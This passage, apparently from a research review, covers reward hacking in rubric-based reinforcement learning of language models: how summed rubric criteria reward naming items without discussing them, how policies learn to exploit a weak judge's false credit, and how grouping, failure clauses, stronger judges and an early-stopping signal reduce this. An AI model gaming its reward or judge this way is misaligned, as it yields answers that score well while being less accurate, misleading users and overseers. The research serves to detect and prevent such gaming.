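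Changing only the aggregation rule recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. This version kept the criteria word for word but grouped them and required all the criteria in a group to be met. The full method, ProRubric, divides the list into two to five groups, rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on rubric coverage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 when the criteria were summed.

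These results don't establish that ProRubric's groups are better than a single overall judgement. Giving the judge the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, about the same share as ProRubric's 10.8 of 28.1 points. The smaller model's answers were still much less appropriate after ProRubric training than before any training. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether the answers met the physicians' criteria.

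The harm also depends on the subject. Without a rubric, two language-model judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In creative and other writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

### What groups and failure clauses change

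A group of pass-or-fail criteria that must all hold is a minimum, since the lowest verdict decides whether the group gets any credit. Groups therefore take the minimum within each group and a sum across the groups. If the response meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ, and the group's share of the total weight is W, then a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward by

W · (product of the other criteria's probabilities)

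per unit of increase. In a group of four criteria with the other three at 0.9, this is 0.73W. With the other three at 0.3, it is 0.027W. A policy that is far from completing a group thus gets hardly any reward for learning one part of it, much like the plain minimum that Li and colleagues tested.

Before training anything, the researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points:

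| Edit | Sum | Groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the sum, naming an item raised the reward a lot, while removing the most important advice barely lowered it. Grouping eliminated the gain from naming items, but removing the advice still didn't lower the reward much. ProRubric penalised removing the advice somewhat more. It penalised the needless test much more heavily, because a failure clause can forbid something that none of the original criteria cover.

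This type of test is useful because designers can run it before training, but it can only reveal exploits that someone thinks of trying.

### Mistakes by the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the judge was the weak point. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weighted rubric and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly withheld it on 6.8%. For a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.

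Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit the policy had just begun to earn was rejected by all three stronger models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the policy was mostly learning to satisfy the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge continued to improve.

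Wrongly low verdicts don't attract a policy in this way. Under a sum, a criterion that the judge keeps wrongly rejecting stops affecting training, since every response in a GRPO group gets the same zero for it. If a set of criteria must all hold, the same error removes the reward for the whole set.

The judges' most common mistake, which accounted for 36% of the false credit, was accepting a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. This is a concern for ProRubric because its judge gives one verdict on a whole group of criteria. Judging the criteria separately and combining the verdicts in code would avoid that mistake, but it would require more calls to the judge and create more chances of a wrong rejection. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes only the version with one verdict per group.

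Even with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the model before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that mostly check whether something is present and omit important faults. The later paper attributes it to summing the criteria, since changing the combination rule alone recovered some of the loss. The two explanations are compatible, because regrouping the original criteria recovered only a third of the loss from summing, and failure clauses work partly by adding faults that the rubric had omitted.

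Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it. A signal of this kind could help locate proxy points without the true reward, but it tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.
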